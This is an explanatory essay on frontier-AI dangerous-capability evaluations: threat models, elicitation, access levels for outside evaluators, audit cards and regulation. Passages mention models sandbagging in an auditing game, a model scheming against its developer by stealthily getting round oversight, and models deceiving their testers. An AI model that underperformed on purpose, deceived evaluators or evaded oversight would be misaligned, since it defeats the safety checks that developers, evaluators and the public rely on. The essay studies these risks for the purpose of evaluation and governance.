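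Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. He concludes that such charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research. This is a good reason not to assume that the four-month rate always holds. But the slower rate isn't necessarily right for a safety margin, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only an occasional success, whereas a company that hands research to agents needs them to be reliable. On these rough figures, a margin of two doublings would last about ten months at 50% reliability and more than three years at 80%.

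## How developers, outside evaluators and regulators check the assumptions

Developers can disclose the assumptions behind a low score, for example by publishing the threats they considered or the token budget they allowed, but disclosure doesn't show that the assumptions are true. To test an assumption, someone has to run a check that could prove it false.

| Assumption | Disclosing it | Testing it |
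|---|---|---|
| The threat models are complete | Publishing the threats considered and the reasons for leaving others out | Asking a second team for its own list; comparing the list with real incidents |
| The proxy tasks are valid | Explaining why any dangerous model would pass | Running trials with people or on real systems |
| Elicitation was adequate | Reporting the model version, tools, training and token budget | Letting outsiders try to raise the score |

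### What developers write down

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two threat models. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

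Anthropic made the CB-2 decision for Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. The decision is therefore no more reliable than the testing of Mythos 5.1, which is described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

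Biologists who worked through attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 presented guesses as figures, made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch, and rarely produced new ideas.

In another exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, although the specialists still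 noticed technical details that the model had missed. The CB-2 threshold is about whether a model can replace expertise, so this result counts against the decision. It is weak evidence either way, because with only five teams, graders guessing at random would have a one in ten chance of correctly naming both specialist teams.

Anthropic is open about the limits of some proxies. In one test, a model designs DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus without alerting the companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic doesn't rely on this low score, because the automatic grader can reject designs that might work and accept designs that wouldn't. It plans to drop the test. Anthropic also called a high score on a simulated influence campaign inconclusive, because the targets weren't real people.

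To elicit the model's capabilities in tests where refusals were lowering the score, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had no safety training. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic believes this made no significant difference. Anthropic ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final version. These choices are reasonable, but the reader has to take Anthropic's word that the remaining refusals didn't matter.

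Critics object that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have led it to decide that a model had crossed the CB-2 threshold. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than those on previous models. In November, it decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but doubts that the method would give warning before a model does cross it. Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether 30 days would have been enough to trigger CB-2. MCNAIR, in a review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, asks for new CB-2 tests developed with third parties, more tests with people, and independent risk assessments.

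OpenAI gives outsiders less to examine. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi judged that the system card for that model disclosed little compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists three main areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model counts as "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The tests of GPT-6 Astra came close to that description because they used simulated networks and real software, and AISI ran its tests with the cyber safeguards off. OpenAI also had less need to justify using these tests as proxies, because Astra did well on them.

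Google DeepMind had to defend its proxies for Gemini 2.5 Pro because its case rested on low scores. The threat was a model that schemes against its developer, and the company argued that such a model would need stealth (the ability to get round oversight unnoticed) and situational awareness to succeed, so it tested for both. In its framework, the company also says it tries to give models the scaffolding that people are likely to build for them. Because Google DeepMind had written down its argument, the outside reviewers could point to the exact step they found weak.

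### When a developer can't rule out a capability

A developer that can't show that its model lacks a dangerous capability can still apply the safeguards that capability would require. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons (*System card*, 2025). OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use software for its users. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as having reached OpenAI's "High" threshold and applied the corresponding safeguards.

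OpenAI took the same approach to GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that level. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

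Because this approach requires the developer to rule a capability out, a poor test leaves the capability in doubt and the safeguards stay on. In an inability argument, a test that misses the capability makes the model look safe. In the earlier invented example, 623 of 10,000 models were dangerous but scored low. If the developer put safeguards on every model and these stopped 90% of attempts at serious misuse, this would prevent most of the harm from those 623. But 7,600 harmless models that scored low would carry the same restrictions.

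The restrictions affect legitimate users. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1, released to the public with stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says Fable's classifiers also block some harmless requests because the company chose a wide safety margin. Organisations that need the blocked abilities in version 5.2 have to apply for access, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

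The safety claim now depends on the safeguards, and the evidence that they work is often another negative result. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way to get around the safeguards) for Opus 5.5. Like a low capability score, that finding depends on how skilled the testers were and how long they tried.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month classifier gap that Anthropic had overlooked. After disclosing it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low". Blocking dangerous requests also doesn't protect against a model that acts on its own, so OpenAI tightened Astra's isolation and monitoring as well.

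Another drawback is that the developer may do less to measure a model's capabilities. Anthropic says that once it has the necessary safeguards in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. This saves work, but if the safeguards later fail, the developer will know less about how dangerous the model is.

### What outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators can test a developer's assumptions only if they have enough access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They define three levels from the first two:

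| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including internal activity and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the evaluation |

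An inability argument makes a model's release depend on the evaluation, so by this standard the evaluators should usually have AL3 access. They would need that access to fine-tune the model, as the blue team did to expose Cedar in the auditing game.

Many evaluators also have too little time. Charnock and colleagues point out that AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first phase of the auditing game, the blue team had the equivalent of four people working full-time for a week, which wasn't enough to tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones.

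METR has had much better access to Anthropic. It published its critical review of the February Risk Report along with an updated version that anticipated changes to the report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR later spent 11 weeks on an assessment with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data.

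Anthropic uses a doubling of the company's pace of progress due to AI as a threshold for stronger precautions. Its August Risk Report concluded that its models hadn't reached this threshold. METR checked that conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

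Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later and again said that its use of the model didn't double the pace of research. thezvi objects that Anthropic couldn't rule out a doubling, because its own estimate was 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28.

The objection is good but needs a correction, because the threshold covers only the acceleration caused by AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the estimate falls to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.88) and the upper end of the interval to about 2.0, which makes a doubling caused by AI unlikely but hard to rule out. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold after all, because of the progress it expected from future models.

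In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish saying that METR's assessment was separate from this commitment and began well before it. Embedded evaluators could watch elicitation as it happens and ask for another run when a failure looks easy to fix. They might also notice, months before the next report, that a model has crossed a threshold. To do this, they would need to be free to choose what they examine, and the public would benefit only if they could publish their findings.

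### Audit cards and reporting guidance

An audit card is a standard form for reporting how an evaluation was done. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it cover who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators would also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

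Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each of these points. Only 12 discussed assumptions, and none comprehensively. Only seven gave any information about access and resources, and only three about how evaluators were chosen or paid. Reports have probably improved since then, and Anthropic's recent system cards describe many of their limits.

The scores measure only disclosure. An evaluator who said that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for reporting on review. A completed audit card therefore can't show that a model is safe, but other evaluators can use it to decide what to test. For example, readers who know the token limit can judge whether a higher one is worth trying, but most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked didn't state it.

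*What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest, and to explain why the test measures what they say it measures.

ISED's advice on uncertainty could change a safety decision. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the capability threshold were 85%, a developer that published only the score could say that the model was below it, but the interval would show that the model might score above 85% on similar questions.

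ISED accepts that evaluators should withhold some details, such as questions about weapons or ways to bypass safeguards. It suggests giving these details to governments or other trusted bodies and telling the public how the evaluators built and checked the test. It also recommends keeping some questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, requires more than disclosure. Signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity (the result isn't caused by a fault in the test) and external validity (the result carries over to real conditions). Others must also be able to reproduce the results.

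Signatories must use elicitation that is at least state of the art, and must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers. They must also match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers, and the tools and scaffolds the model is likely to have in use. This standard is close to the one for misuse described earlier, and is just as hard to extend to a model acting alone.

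The Code also generally calls for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It requires "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means. Practice can be appropriate if it is "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If they are right, a developer could offer only AL1 access, which is limited to prompts, outputs and minimal information, and still claim to follow best practice.

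Signatories also agree to go ahead only if they consider the risks acceptable. This is weaker than Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to halt unless there is adequate justification for continuing, because the developer itself judges whether the risks are acceptable.

Illinois's audit law adds an outside check that applies whether or not a developer has signed a code. How much an audit supports an inability argument will depend on what the auditor examines. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without checking whether those tests would detect a dangerous model. To test the assumptions, the auditor would have to rerun some evaluations, try to raise the scores or commission an independent list of threats.

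### Secrecy, cost and independence

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. McCandlish defends Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment by arguing that publishing what drives the company's acceleration would show competitors how to go faster. He concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Readers therefore know that material is missing, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

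Secrecy doesn't always prevent outside checks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Even when publication would be harmful, a developer could show the evidence to a second evaluator or a government body. Charnock and colleagues suggest secure document rooms, temporary accounts and software that lets evaluators study a model without copying its weights. Some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or awkward for routine use.

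Outside evaluations also take up developers' time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think that common standards and a single contact person would reduce the work. The Code of Practice gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. That is about 28 calendar days, or nearly a third of a doubling period if task length doubles every 89 days. A longer evaluation can find more, but its results are older by the time the model is released. Evaluators could start with earlier versions of the model and use the last few days to check the final one.

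Outside evaluators have a harder time staying independent while developers decide whom to invite. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. It still needs Anthropic's permission to return. METR has twice disagreed publicly with parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which is good evidence that this dependence hasn't silenced it. A less established evaluator might be more cautious.

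Someone other than the company's management could choose the evaluators. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request an outside review of the Risk Report. It hadn't done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.
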